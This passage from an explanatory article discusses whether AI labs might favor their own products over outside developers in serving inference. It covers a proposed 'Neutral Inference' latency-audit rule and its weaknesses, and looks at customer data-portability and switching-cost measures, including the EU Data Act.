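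Besanson and Celani give no example of a lab doing this. Rijo reports that Anthropic tells investors that developers on its platform get the same building blocks it uses for its own applications, but developers could still get them later or at different speeds. A lab has the strongest incentive to favor its own products when chips are scarce, because some requests then have to wait. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Narayanan and Kapur, expects the leading labs to let their token businesses decay to protect their more profitable products.

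Besanson and Celani propose a set of rules called Neutral Inference for any lab that other companies can't easily replace and that competes with them. The lab would have to serve outside developers as well as its own products, keep records of how its agents choose services, and offer similar buyers similar terms. For a week, auditors would send identical requests through the routes used by the lab's own products and by outside developers, allowing for region, load and the service the customer had paid for. If 95% of the lab's own requests finished within 4 seconds and 95% of a competitor's within 4.8, the gap would be 20%, above the suggested threshold of 15%, and the lab would have to justify it. Fines would depend on the lab's inference revenue.

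The test would catch crude discrimination and be easy to run, because it needs neither private data nor the model's parameters. But a lab could stay just under the 15% threshold, and Besanson and Celani worry most about small, lasting disadvantages. The rules also do little about the price squeeze, because a lab's own application isn't a buyer whose terms anyone can compare. And they would apply to few labs as long as companies like Cursor can turn to three or four suppliers or an open model.

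Narayanan and Kapur are more concerned about customers than about competitors. They want standards that let different systems work together, rules that let customers take their data elsewhere, and disclosure of what switching would cost, all before companies become dependent. They think the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have paid too much attention to chips, cloud computing and models, and too little to products.

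The European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers since September 2025 to help customers move to a competitor, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. A similar rule for AI products could cover conversation histories, stored memory and custom instructions. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of switching from $200,000 to $100,000 would reduce the supplier's maximum premium over its rival's price from a third to a sixth. The remaining cost would be harder to reduce by regulation, because the company would still have to test the new system and its staff would have to learn to use it.
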